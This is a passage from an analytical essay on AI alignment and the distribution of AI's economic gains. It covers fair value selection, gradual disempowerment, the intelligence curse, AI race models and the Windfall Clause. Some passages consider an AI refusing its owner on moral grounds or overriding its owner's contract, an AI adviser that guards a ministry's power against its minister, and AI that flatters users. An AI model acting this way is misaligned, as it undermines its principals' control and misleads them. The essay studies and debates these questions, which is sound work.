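In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) looks for a fair way to choose that standard. He doesn't think the main task is to discover the true moral theory and program it into machines, because even someone who had found it couldn't persuade everyone else, so building it into powerful AI would impose it on them. He considers three ways to choose principles that people with different values could accept.

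**Shared principles.** Developers could start from principles that most cultures already endorse, such as human rights. Rights against violence have wide support but give little guidance on how to share wealth, and the rights that give more, such as those to food, healthcare and education, have less support. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 AI ethics codes, which found that many converged on five principles, including justice and fairness. But people who agree that AI should be fair may disagree about whether fairness requires only unbiased procedures or also covers who gains and who loses. Companies produced the largest group of codes, while Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation.

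One way to choose an AI's goals is to add up people's views, either by voting or by having an AI combine their preferences. Both methods face the problems that Condorcet and Arrow found. Gabriel, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, adds that people who have always had little may learn to want less. If a poor patient asks for one doctor's visit a year and a rich patient asks for six, an AI that gives both what they ask for preserves the inequality.

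In Rawls's "veil of ignorance" thought experiment, people choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. Gabriel thinks people behind this veil would probably want AI to be safe. He suggests more tentatively that they might also choose a principle against large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out. A strong version of that principle would require AI to do the most for the worst-off. Applied globally, it would mean that AI had to benefit the world's poorest people to count as aligned, so solving alignment would require solving a large part of the distribution problem.

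LaCroix doubts that a fair procedure would be enough. Even if everyone accepted it, the AI could pursue a poor proxy for the chosen principle, and people might not be able to see what it was doing. He also expects people with more power and expertise to have more influence over any real procedure.

### Choosing without knowing your place

People can't forget who they are, but experimenters can hide some of what they stand to gain. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), including Gabriel, recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Participants earned a bonus for harvesting trees in a group of four, and some fields had far more trees than others. The other three players were computer programs, though the researchers told participants this only in the fourth study.

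Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant. The assistant could either help the players who started with the fewest trees or collect as many trees as possible by helping the players who had the best fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the rest found out afterwards.

In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their field were more likely to choose the principle that helped the disadvantaged. The veil multiplied the odds by 9.3 in the small first study, and by 2.6 and 2.2 in the two largest. If half of those who knew their field chose to help the disadvantaged, odds 2.6 times higher would mean that about 72% of the others did. The fifth study, which replaced the descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", showed no significant effect, so people may need to read a description of a principle before the veil influences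 them.

Weidinger and colleagues then assigned the participants new fields and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged now had a good field and would earn more by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who hadn't. People who had chosen the largest harvest and then got a poor field mostly switched, whether they had chosen behind the veil (29% kept their principle) or not (33%). These results are less impressive than they look because the second round was hypothetical, so participants lost no money by keeping their principle.

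The studies also examined why people chose as they did. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political views for 2.5% or less. But participants gave their reasons after the harvest, and "it was fairer" is almost a description of helping the disadvantaged, so I would put more weight on the choices than on the explanations.

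These choices were fairly narrow, since the harvest bonus was at most £1.50, the participants all lived in the United Kingdom, and there were only two principles. Some earlier experiments, which weren't about AI, found support for a mixed principle that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total. Even so, alignment and distribution clearly overlap in this game, because choosing the AI's principle and dividing its benefits were the same decision. Nobody in the game owned the AI, and Weidinger and colleagues leave the question of whether ownership would change people's choices to future research.

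### An AI that obeys and an AI that judges

Suppose a landlord who owns 900 of a town's 1,000 homes asks an AI to help him buy the other 100 and raise all the rents. An obedient AI helps him, and considers the tenants only if he does. An AI that acts on moral values might refuse, because most people's moral values include some sense of fairness. This gives anyone who expects AI to be moral a reason to think that solving alignment would also help prevent extreme inequality.

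An AI that works for humanity might not help much. If its values favoured the largest total wealth, it might approve of the purchase. If it refused, the landlord would still own 900 homes and could look for a more obedient AI. Developers would have good reason to sell him one, since most people would rather pay for an assistant that works for them than for one that works for humanity.

Korinek and Balwit propose imposing some social norms directly on AI systems, as well as on their operators, which would make it harder for him to switch. If every AI on the market had to meet the same enforceable norms, an unethical company would have less room to misbehave. Norms can also be easier to enforce on AI than on people. They argue, for example, that it is easier to check a lending algorithm for bias than to check the individual decisions of loan officers. But if the norm forbids AI from helping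 anyone buy a whole town, lawmakers have made the decision about distribution and the AI only carries it out.

If the AI makes moral decisions for itself, people have to trust its judgement. Someone who was glad when it refused to help the landlord might be alarmed when it refused, on the same grounds, to help an elected government cut taxes. Gabriel sees this danger in building a single moral doctrine into AI.

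A common reply to the hope for moral AI is that alignment isn't the same as moral achievement. People spend most of their income on themselves, their families and their friends. If AI does what they want, it will mostly make them richer, and they will probably keep spending the same way. If they do, obedient AI will reproduce whatever concern for fairness its owners and governments already have. Optimists expect very rich people to run out of selfish wants and turn to moral projects. That could happen, but people today are far richer than their ancestors and aren't obviously more generous.

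### Whether the values can wait

The reply assumes that engineers can learn how to align AI first and leave society to choose the goals later. Gabriel calls this the "simple thesis" and doubts it. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a reward, so he thinks it probably suits moral theories that maximise something, such as utilitarianism, better than theories based on rights. It may be hard to guarantee that a system built to maximise a total will never violate one person's rights in order to increase that total.

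Grietzer calls the same assumption "content indifference". He accepts that a method for aligning AI to any goal is logically possible, perhaps by reading values directly from the brain. But he thinks it equally plausible that some values will be easy to express with one training method and very unnatural with another. Early AI may also change the economy and people's beliefs before anyone chooses the values for later systems.

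The hidden voting rule that Halpern and colleagues describe is good evidence for this view, because a developer who uses human feedback without thinking about fairness still gets a rule that favours broadly acceptable answers. Methods that infer people's values from their behaviour don't avoid moral choices either. Gabriel points out that somebody still has to decide whose behaviour to include.

For distribution, though, I think the method and the target are easier to separate than Gabriel's argument suggests. The sum and the worst-off rule each give a single number, so the same training method could in principle maximise either. In 2020, Gabriel wrote that understanding moral reasons was well beyond most AI systems. Language models can now discuss such reasons, and developers can give them written principles and revise them later. Halpern and colleagues note that people still have to agree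 on the principles, and someone has to decide what happens when two of them conflict.

### Who owns the assistant

Even when an AI follows an ideal principle, the division of its benefits also depends on who owns it and what they charge. Suppose a company owns the tree-harvesting assistant. Following the worst-off rule, the assistant collects 40 extra trees for the poorest player, but the company charges him 35 of them, so he gains 5. If the four players owned the assistant together and split the fee equally, he would get 8.75 trees back and gain 13.75. If a government provided it free, he would gain all 40 (before any taxes to pay for it).

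A moral AI might refuse to work for a company that charged so much, or it might hand over the trees without collecting the fee. Its values would then affect the income from ownership too, but only because it had overridden its owner's contract. Few people who want AI to stay under human control would be comfortable with that.

The overlap will probably grow as people delegate more decisions to AI. An AI that only harvests trees affects distribution through the players it helps. If AI systems also set wages, prices and interest rates, and decide who qualifies for benefits, how the gains are divided will depend much more on their goals. The law will still determine who owns these systems, and ownership usually determines who chooses their goals. Participants in the harvesting game could choose the AI's goals only because the experimenters let them.

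## What happens to institutions when they no longer need human labour

People usually get a say because somebody needs something from them. A factory owner who ignores her workers risks a strike, and a president who ignores his soldiers risks a coup. If machines do the work and the fighting, neither has to listen. Some writers therefore argue that an unequal distribution of economic power would itself cause misalignment in governments and companies, rather than in machines.

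### How people could lose influence by degrees

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work. People influence these institutions as voters and consumers, but also as employees, taxpayers, soldiers and artists. AI that did this work better could remove much of that influence without a sudden takeover.

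An insurance company might replace its claims staff with AI because the AI is cheaper. If its rivals did the same, wages in the industry would fall. People with less money buy less, so companies would pay more attention to rich customers and to other businesses. Managers would then let AI set prices and sign contracts, because a company that waits for a person to approve each contract would lose business to one that doesn't.

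The government now collects less tax from insurance clerks and more from companies that run AI. Suppose the finance minister can afford either a nursing college or a power station for data centres. When hospitals needed nurses, the tax those nurses paid helped to pay for the college. If robots do the nursing, only the power station helps to pay for itself. Politicians still make the decisions in name, but AI systems advise them, draft the laws and carry them out. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the end point as an effective state, governed by AI, that has lost the means of democratic participation.

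Culture changes as well. A belief that left people too ill to farm or fight used to weaken any society that adopted it, which limited how far such beliefs could spread. That limit disappears once AI does the farming and fighting. AI would also produce most of the news, songs and stories from which people learn what to want.

These changes reinforce each other. A company that pays a third of a government's taxes can ask for laws that suit it. News written by its AI can persuade voters to accept those laws, which may then let the company replace more people.

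No AI in this story disobeys anyone. The insurer's system settles claims as the insurer wishes, and the minister's adviser is right that the power station will bring in more money. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, every system could have direct alignment while the country's institutions drift away from what its people want. Eckersley feared that bad incentives would produce dangerous AI, but in this case AI that works as intended gives institutions bad incentives.

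### AI revenue and oil revenue

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), reaches a similar conclusion from the history of oil. Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after people because people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power. Suppose a government spends $150,000 educating a child, who then pays $400,000 more in tax over her life than she would have without an education. Her education is a good investment even for a government that cares nothing about her. If AI does every job she might have done, the government spends the $150,000 and gets no extra tax back.

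Countries that depend on oil or minerals already have a weaker form of this problem. Their governments can make money from these resources even if their citizens are uneducated. Such countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the *resource curse*. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI doesn't run out, and it could replace the officials and soldiers too.

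A common reply is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine accept that parents might, but those without an income couldn't pay the teachers, and the government would have no financial reason to.

Oil affects countries differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

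Drago and Laine don't find Oman reassuring, because a ruler who grants welfare to prevent a revolt can take it back when the danger passes, and AI surveillance and armed drones might end the danger for good. They give an ancient example of how weapons affect equality. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and this elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

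Dean Ball makes a more general argument about the state, that political power has always rested on the cooperation of many people, including the soldiers and police who enforce orders, the officials who run the bureaucracy and the taxpayers who fund it. He quotes the philosopher David Hume's observation that rulers have only opinion to support them. If AI takes over these people's roles, rulers may no longer need to bargain with the public, and people could lose their influence even if they still vote. Ball wants a balance in which no small group can dominate everyone else, but he doesn't want to spread power as widely as possible, because a world in which anyone could easily harm millions would be dangerous too.

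In all three accounts, most people could lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that even presidents and chief executives could lose control of the institutions they lead, which is much harder to establish.

### How much governments depend on workers now

Taxes on labour supply roughly half of government tax revenue in the OECD, an organisation whose members are mostly wealthy, and taxes on consumption supply about 30%, according to an *Economist* column that Mint republished. OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) gives a breakdown for 2023:

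| Tax | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Social security contributions | 25.5% |
| Personal income tax | 23.7% |
| Value added tax | 20.5% |
| Other taxes on consumption | 10.8% |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9% |
| Property and other taxes | 7.6% |

The top two rows add up to about half of all revenue, but that includes income tax on dividends and pensions. If 60% of income tax came from employees' pay, labour would supply about 40% of all revenue.

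The *Economist* column warns that this tax base would collapse if labour's share of income became very low, but its own averages suggest that total revenue could fall much less than revenue from labour. Workers have historically received about two dollars for every dollar that went to owners of capital. In a country where workers earn $200 billion and owners $100 billion, the government might raise $50 billion from labour, $30 billion from consumption, and $20 billion from capital and property. If AI cut wages to $50 billion and raised profits to $250 billion, while tax rates and total spending stayed the same, labour would bring in $12.5 billion, consumption $30 billion, and capital $50 billion. The government would lose 7.5% of its revenue, but the part that comes from workers would fall from 50% to less than 14%. It could still afford to help people, but would have much less financial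 reason to do so.

A country that rents its AI from abroad could have the opposite problem, with a government that is as loyal to its voters as ever but unable to support them. If the extra $150 billion of profit goes to foreign companies that pay no tax there, taxes on capital still bring in only $20 billion. If spending halves along with the country's income, consumption taxes bring in $15 billion, and total revenue falls to $47.5 billion.

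Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If other countries came to depend on AI companies to a similar degree, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. There is little sign of this so far, and dependence on workers' taxes was, if anything, increasing in 2024. Social security contributions grew faster than the economy that year in 26 of 36 countries, and revenue from personal income tax rose in 28 of them as governments raised effective tax rates on labour (OECD, 2025).

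### What has happened to jobs

If institutions come to depend less on workers, hiring should change before tax revenue does. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied American payroll records up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap had been 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

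The change affected employment more than base pay, and came mostly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than from dismissals or resignations. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where AI mostly helps people do their work. Young people also did worse in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers did better in those that rely on knowledge gained through practice.

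Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates for the gap when the research first appeared in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms. But they don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use.

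SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain. Studies of unemployment have found much smaller effects. Digital Applied (2026), a guide for businesses, reports that an Anthropic study in March 2026 found only a small and statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between exposed workers and others, and that an IMF analysis of Denmark found no general rise in unemployment. These findings are compatible with the Stanford result, because a graduate who works in a café instead of an insurance office isn't counted in insurance employment but isn't unemployed either. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the field as still at a very early stage.

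A 19% gap for one age group in some occupations is a long way from an economy that doesn't need people. It is also a poor measure of people's influence, which depends on whether an employer or a government could manage if they refused to work. An army could automate its drones and still need mechanics, who could ground them by refusing to work. But a government could stop needing human police while most civilians still had jobs.

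### Norway, pensioners and voters

Norway's government looks after its citizens even though oil revenue makes it less dependent on their taxes. The country ranks second in the world on the United Nations' index of human development, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine attribute this to the stable democracy, honest officials and active press that Norway had before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

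Norway's experience with oil is good evidence that strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't depend on workers. It is less reassuring about AI, because about 70% of the Norwegian government's revenue still comes from other sources, and Norwegians still staff the ministries, courts and police. Nobody knows how a democracy would fare if it needed hardly anyone's labour. Drago and Laine also warn that few countries resemble Norway, and that freedom declined around the world in 2024 for the 19th year in a row.

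Retired people are another awkward case for the theory. Most will never work again, yet rich democracies pay them pensions and treat their illnesses. Governments may do this out of decency or because pensioners vote. But a government that stopped paying pensions would also anger the people whose labour it needs, because pensioners' children work and today's workers expect to retire one day. If everyone lived on a pension, the government would no longer have this reason to keep paying.

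The right to vote doesn't depend on earning a wage. If AI put nine-tenths of voters out of work, they would still have nine-tenths of the votes and could elect a government that taxed AI companies heavily. People whose labour is no longer needed can therefore keep their political power as long as elections decide who governs.

But somebody has to act on the result. Officials have to collect the tax, and a president who loses has to leave office. If he tries to stay, human soldiers and police might refuse to help him, as they might refuse to carry out an illegal crackdown, but AI that obeyed him personally would not refuse. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would do great harm. Carvalho thinks AI could also lead to abundance and unprecedented freedom.

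People might also act before they lose the means to do so. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the belief that AI will soon end most jobs could cause strikes and new laws while most people still have jobs and are able to strike.

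Resistance of this kind could come early enough to matter, but Jedlička gives no strong reason to expect it to succeed. Much may depend on how equal a country already is. Krugman thinks the United States of the 1950s and 1960s, with its strongly progressive taxes and robust antitrust policy, would have contained most of the damage from AI. He describes today's concentration of wealth as both a cause and an effect of policies that favour a tiny elite. On that view, the feedback that Kulveit and colleagues describe began long before AI. Krugman allows, however, that the shock of AI might provoke a reaction against oligarchy.

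### Whether aligned advisers would raise the alarm

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why powerful people would let themselves lose control if they had AI that told them the truth. A president could ask the AI whether a policy would eventually lead her to lose all her power, and drop the policy if so. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so only dozens of people might have to cooperate.

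Davidson also doubts that AI systems would end up with most of the money. If they earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the humans who own them. If they do earn wages, competition between copies could push those wages down to little more than the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. He therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that a future in which alignment succeeds and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

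This is a serious objection to the claim that everyone would lose control, but even if it is right, most of the concern about distribution remains. An insurance clerk who has lost her job and her influence does not benefit when a few dozen other people keep theirs. Davidson himself finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power to the owners of capital and AI without anyone plotting a coup.

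It also matters whom an adviser serves. An AI loyal to a finance ministry might protect the ministry's budget and authority at the minister's expense. The minister could end up like the King, in whose name Britain still collects taxes though he has almost no say in how the government spends them. The comparison is imperfect because a minister might not notice the loss of power, whereas British monarchs knew they were losing it. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and their successors drove out James II.

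A leader who understood the danger might still feel unable to stop for fear of falling behind competitors. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One lets AI make every decision and grows by 12% a year, while the other's directors insist on approving major decisions and it grows by 10%. After 30 years, the first is about 30 times its original size and the second about 17 times, so the cautious company is smaller but still important. If the directors' delays cut its growth to 2%, it won't even have doubled, and its rival will be more than 16 times as large. The argument from competition therefore depends on how much keeping people in charge slows growth. It also depends on governments not requiring human approval at both companies, since that would remove most of the cautious company's disadvantage.

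Some people may not want honest advice. Davidson imagines a market in which customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and companies sell what customers prefer. If someone pointed out the danger, others would take it as an attack on their status. He regards this as a form of misalignment, though a milder one than an AI that tries to seize power. Customers might disagree, since the AI gave them the flattery they asked for.

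Davidson gives two more reasons for waiting. A slow loss of power gives people time to study the problem and respond, probably with help from better AI. Delegating decisions to AI also isn't harmful in itself, since a well-aligned AI could decide more wisely than a selfish or incompetent politician. The danger is greatest if people can no longer take back control, and a slow process can still reach that point before most people notice.

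### Payments without bargaining power

Suppose a government taxes AI to pay every citizen $2,000 a month. This would prevent poverty even if owners of capital received all income before tax. But it might not give people back the influence they had as workers.

A million workers who each pay $1,000 a month in tax can cost a government $1 billion by striking for a month, but a million people who each receive $2,000 a month from the government would save it $2 billion by refusing a month's payment in protest. Payments can also make people easier to control. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on government payments has nothing else if they stop, so an official could threaten to cut off anyone who joined a demonstration.

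The money would still give people some influence. They could fund newspapers, lawyers and political parties, and companies would compete for their business. That would keep at least part of the economy working for ordinary people even if none of them had a job. But this influence would last only as long as the payments did.

Shares in AI companies would be harder to take away than a grant, because the government would have to seize people's property instead of changing its budget. The *Economist* column in Mint suggests that shares might also do more than tax-funded payments to satisfy people who lost their jobs, and points out that many workers already own some through their pensions. But a small shareholder has little control over a company, and Borretti's warning that a state might seize the property of owners it doesn't need also applies to shares.

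Some optimists expect AI to create so much wealth that supporting everyone will cost almost nothing. Drago and Laine agree that abundance would reduce the harm, but they point out that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural limit. A country that spends a tenth of its income on its citizens may fear falling behind one that spends the same money on more AI, and that fear could persist however rich both countries became.

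The claim that unequal distribution causes misaligned institutions therefore needs some qualification. Equal incomes wouldn't prevent misalignment if a few people controlled the machines, the police and the payments, and inequality wouldn't necessarily cause it if people could still remove their leaders and block cuts to the payments. The argument is mostly about who can hurt those in power by refusing to cooperate, so a policy that shares money without sharing control addresses only part of the problem.

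Drago and Laine think better laws and institutions are necessary but wouldn't be stable on their own. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive, so that powerful organisations still have a reason to invest in them, and they want many people to control AI instead of a few. They say this also requires alignment research, because governments that fear rogue AI will be tempted to put all AI under central control. Tools that make people more productive could preserve their bargaining power for some time. But if AI eventually does every job better and more cheaply without human help, even people with excellent tools will gain little leverage by withholding their work.

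## Whether sharing the gains would make AI development safer

Developers think about who will profit from AI while they are still building it, so plans for dividing the gains could affect how safe it is. A company that expects the winner of a race to take everything has a reason to hurry, for example by testing less. If it expected to do reasonably well even after losing, it might take more care.

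### A race between two companies

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. A team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 1 scores 0.5, so it loses to a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.7.

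The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the others, ranging from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

A simpler case shows how enmity affects safety. Suppose two equally capable companies both take every precaution. Each wins half the time, so each expects

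½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − e) = 1 − e/2

Suppose two companies are racing to build advanced AI. For each company, winning is worth 1, a win by its rival is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 1 − e/2. If one company cuts corners, it is certain to win but runs a 20% risk of disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.8. Cutting corners is therefore the better choice only if e is above 0.4.

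For example, if the winner earns $100 billion and the loser gets nothing, the same as everyone gets after a disaster, then e is 1. A company that stays safe can expect $50 billion on average, and one that cuts corners can expect $80 billion. If the winner has to pay the loser $40 billion, staying safe is still worth $50 billion on average, but cutting corners is worth only 80% of $60 billion, or $48 billion. Any payment above $37.5 billion removes the motive to cut corners.

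Sharing the gains doesn't remove a company's motive to cut corners when its rival already has. If e is 0.2 and the rival has cut corners, a company that stays safe is certain to lose and expects 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it cuts corners too, it wins half the time and expects 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Both companies would do better if both stayed safe, at 0.9 each, but each needs some way to check that the other is staying safe.

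Sharing the prize also works less well when companies believe the danger is small. If they think the risk of disaster is 5% instead of 20%, they gain from cutting corners whenever e is above 0.1, and the winner would have to hand over more than $47 billion to prevent that.

### More teams and more information

In the full model, teams can choose any level of safety. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.2 ahead of the next team, and the enmity between teams is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team gets 0.3 by losing, but it could get almost 0.4 by lowering its own safety to just under 0.4 and winning. If the leader chooses 0.4, the second team gets 0.2 by losing and could get no more than that by winning, so it doesn't try. The leader therefore sets its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity, which is 0.4 here and leaves a 60% chance of disaster.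 Halving the enmity would double the leader's safety level to 0.8.

Armstrong and colleagues derive the average risk of disaster under three assumptions about what teams know. With μ set to 2, their formulas give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
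| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, except when capability matters much more than caution and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against a large field. For example, when the relative importance of capability (μ) is 4 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

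The surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their positions. A leader who can see a rival close behind knows that a small cut in safety might decide the race, while a team that knows nothing about its position has no particular reason to think it will.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has a single round, every team has the same enmity, and nobody knows the size of μ. But the finding that people take fewer risks when losing is less bad for them doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Whether sharing the gains would make losing less bad depends on why people fear it. If a government fears that its rival will use AI to dominate it, a promise of money won't reduce its enmity much.

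### The Windfall Clause

The best-developed proposal for sharing the prize is a promise that companies would make in advance. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of any profits so large that they have no historical precedent. They propose a sliding scale, as an illustration, based on a company's profits as a share of the whole world's output:

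| Profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output, so the company would have owed nothing. A company that made $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world's output might be $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion.

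Signing would cost little today because such profits are unlikely. If a company has a 1% chance of making that $5 trillion every year from 2060, and discounts the future at 10% a year, the promise costs it about $650 million now. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would allow the promise because of its low expected cost, since courts judge a decision by what directors could expect when they made it. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked modest then and later earned him over $5.3 billion before tax.

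They designed the clause to reduce inequality and help people who lose their jobs. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added it to the race model and found that it could also make development safer. The money goes to good causes, not to rivals, but a company minds losing less if the winner's profits pay for vaccines. If the winner donates a share τ of the prize, enmity falls from e to

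e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Here d measures how much companies dislike the donations. It is 0 if they value donated money as much as profit they keep, and 1 if they consider it no better than a disaster. With e at 0.5, d at 0.2 and a pledge of half the prize, enmity falls to about 0.28.

Companies could gain from signing. With two companies, μ at 2 and e at 0.5, each expects a payoff of about 0.58 without a clause. If both pledge the whole prize, neither has any reason to cut corners, so there is no disaster and each gets 1 − d. Signing is worthwhile if d is at most about 0.4. With five companies the race is more dangerous, so they have more to gain from ending it, and the limit on d rises to about 0.67.

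The clause as O'Keefe and colleagues sketched it would still not stop the two companies from cutting corners, because its donation rates are too low. To bring enmity down from 1 to 0.4, the level at which they stop cutting corners, the companies would have to pledge at least 60% of the prize, even if they valued the donations as highly as their own money. Under the clause, the company with $5 trillion would donate less than 10%, and a company that earned the entire world's output would donate only 47%. A clause meant to make the race safer would have to require much larger donations than one meant to help the unemployed.

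O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign early because, as Forethought argues, sharing is less attractive to a company that already expects to win. But Bova and colleagues find that knowing who is ahead often makes companies more willing to sign. For example, if d is 0.2, a pledge of about 65% would let the leader with a safety level of 0.4 take every precaution without being overtaken, and would raise its expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.87. However, a leader so far ahead that it could take every precaution without a pledge would gain nothing by signing, and it is also the company most likely to collect the windfall.

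### Whether anyone could enforce it

Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that nobody can benefit from a safer race without signing. But a single company, or a state laboratory abroad, could then block the clause by refusing. If only some companies signed, investors might move their money to the others. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest donating shares instead of cash, so that a company that signs could still offer new investors a prior claim on its profits. They admit that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid bad incentives of this kind.

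The clause's proponents have answers to the more obvious ways to avoid paying. The clause could count the profits of the whole corporate group, so a company couldn't escape it by moving money to a subsidiary. Selling the AI to a company that hadn't signed wouldn't work either, because the sale price would count as profit.

Enforcement in court is a bigger problem. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post by a law student, warns that English courts might strike out a term meant to secure adequate damages because it looks like a penalty. Even a perfect contract needs a court that can make the loser pay. A company that owed this money would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the charities access to any AI that would help the company in court, but this would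 help only if the company still obeyed court orders.

The clause therefore becomes harder to enforce as the windfall grows and sharing it matters more. It might still work for moderate windfalls, where a company is rich but not above the law.

### OpenAI's cap and its replacement

OpenAI tried something similar with its own investors. In 2019 it created a company to raise money and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above that was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the non-profit would get $2 billion.

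Whether a cap makes people more careful depends on what they fear. An investor who cares only about money gets nothing if her company loses or if there is a disaster, so in the two-company example she does better by cutting corners whether the prize is $1 billion or $3 billion. Suppose she also fears for her own life, so that winning is worth 3 to her, losing 0 and a disaster −1. Her expected value is then 2.2 from cutting corners and 1.5 from staying safe. If a cap reduces the value of winning to 0.5, those figures become 0.2 and 0.25, and staying safe is better. A low enough cap can therefore make people cautious if they think a disaster would be worse than losing, but a cap of 100 times the original investment still leaves a lot to win.

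OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with and start assisting another project if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. This promise fits the race model better because keeping it would reduce both the number of teams and their enmity, but no rival has a contract it could use to enforce it.

The cap lasted six years, until October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, the right to more if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years, and the power to appoint the company's directors.

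The Foundation now gains from moderate success but gives up most of what it would have received from extreme success. Suppose investors' caps had added up to $500 billion. If the company eventually paid out $400 billion, the non-profit would get nothing under the old rules and $104 billion from a 26% stake under the new ones. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the non-profit would get $4.5 trillion under the old rules and $1.3 trillion under the new ones, plus whatever the extra shares brought. Long before there was any windfall, the change removed the part of the arrangement that most resembled a windfall clause.

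### Who controls Anthropic

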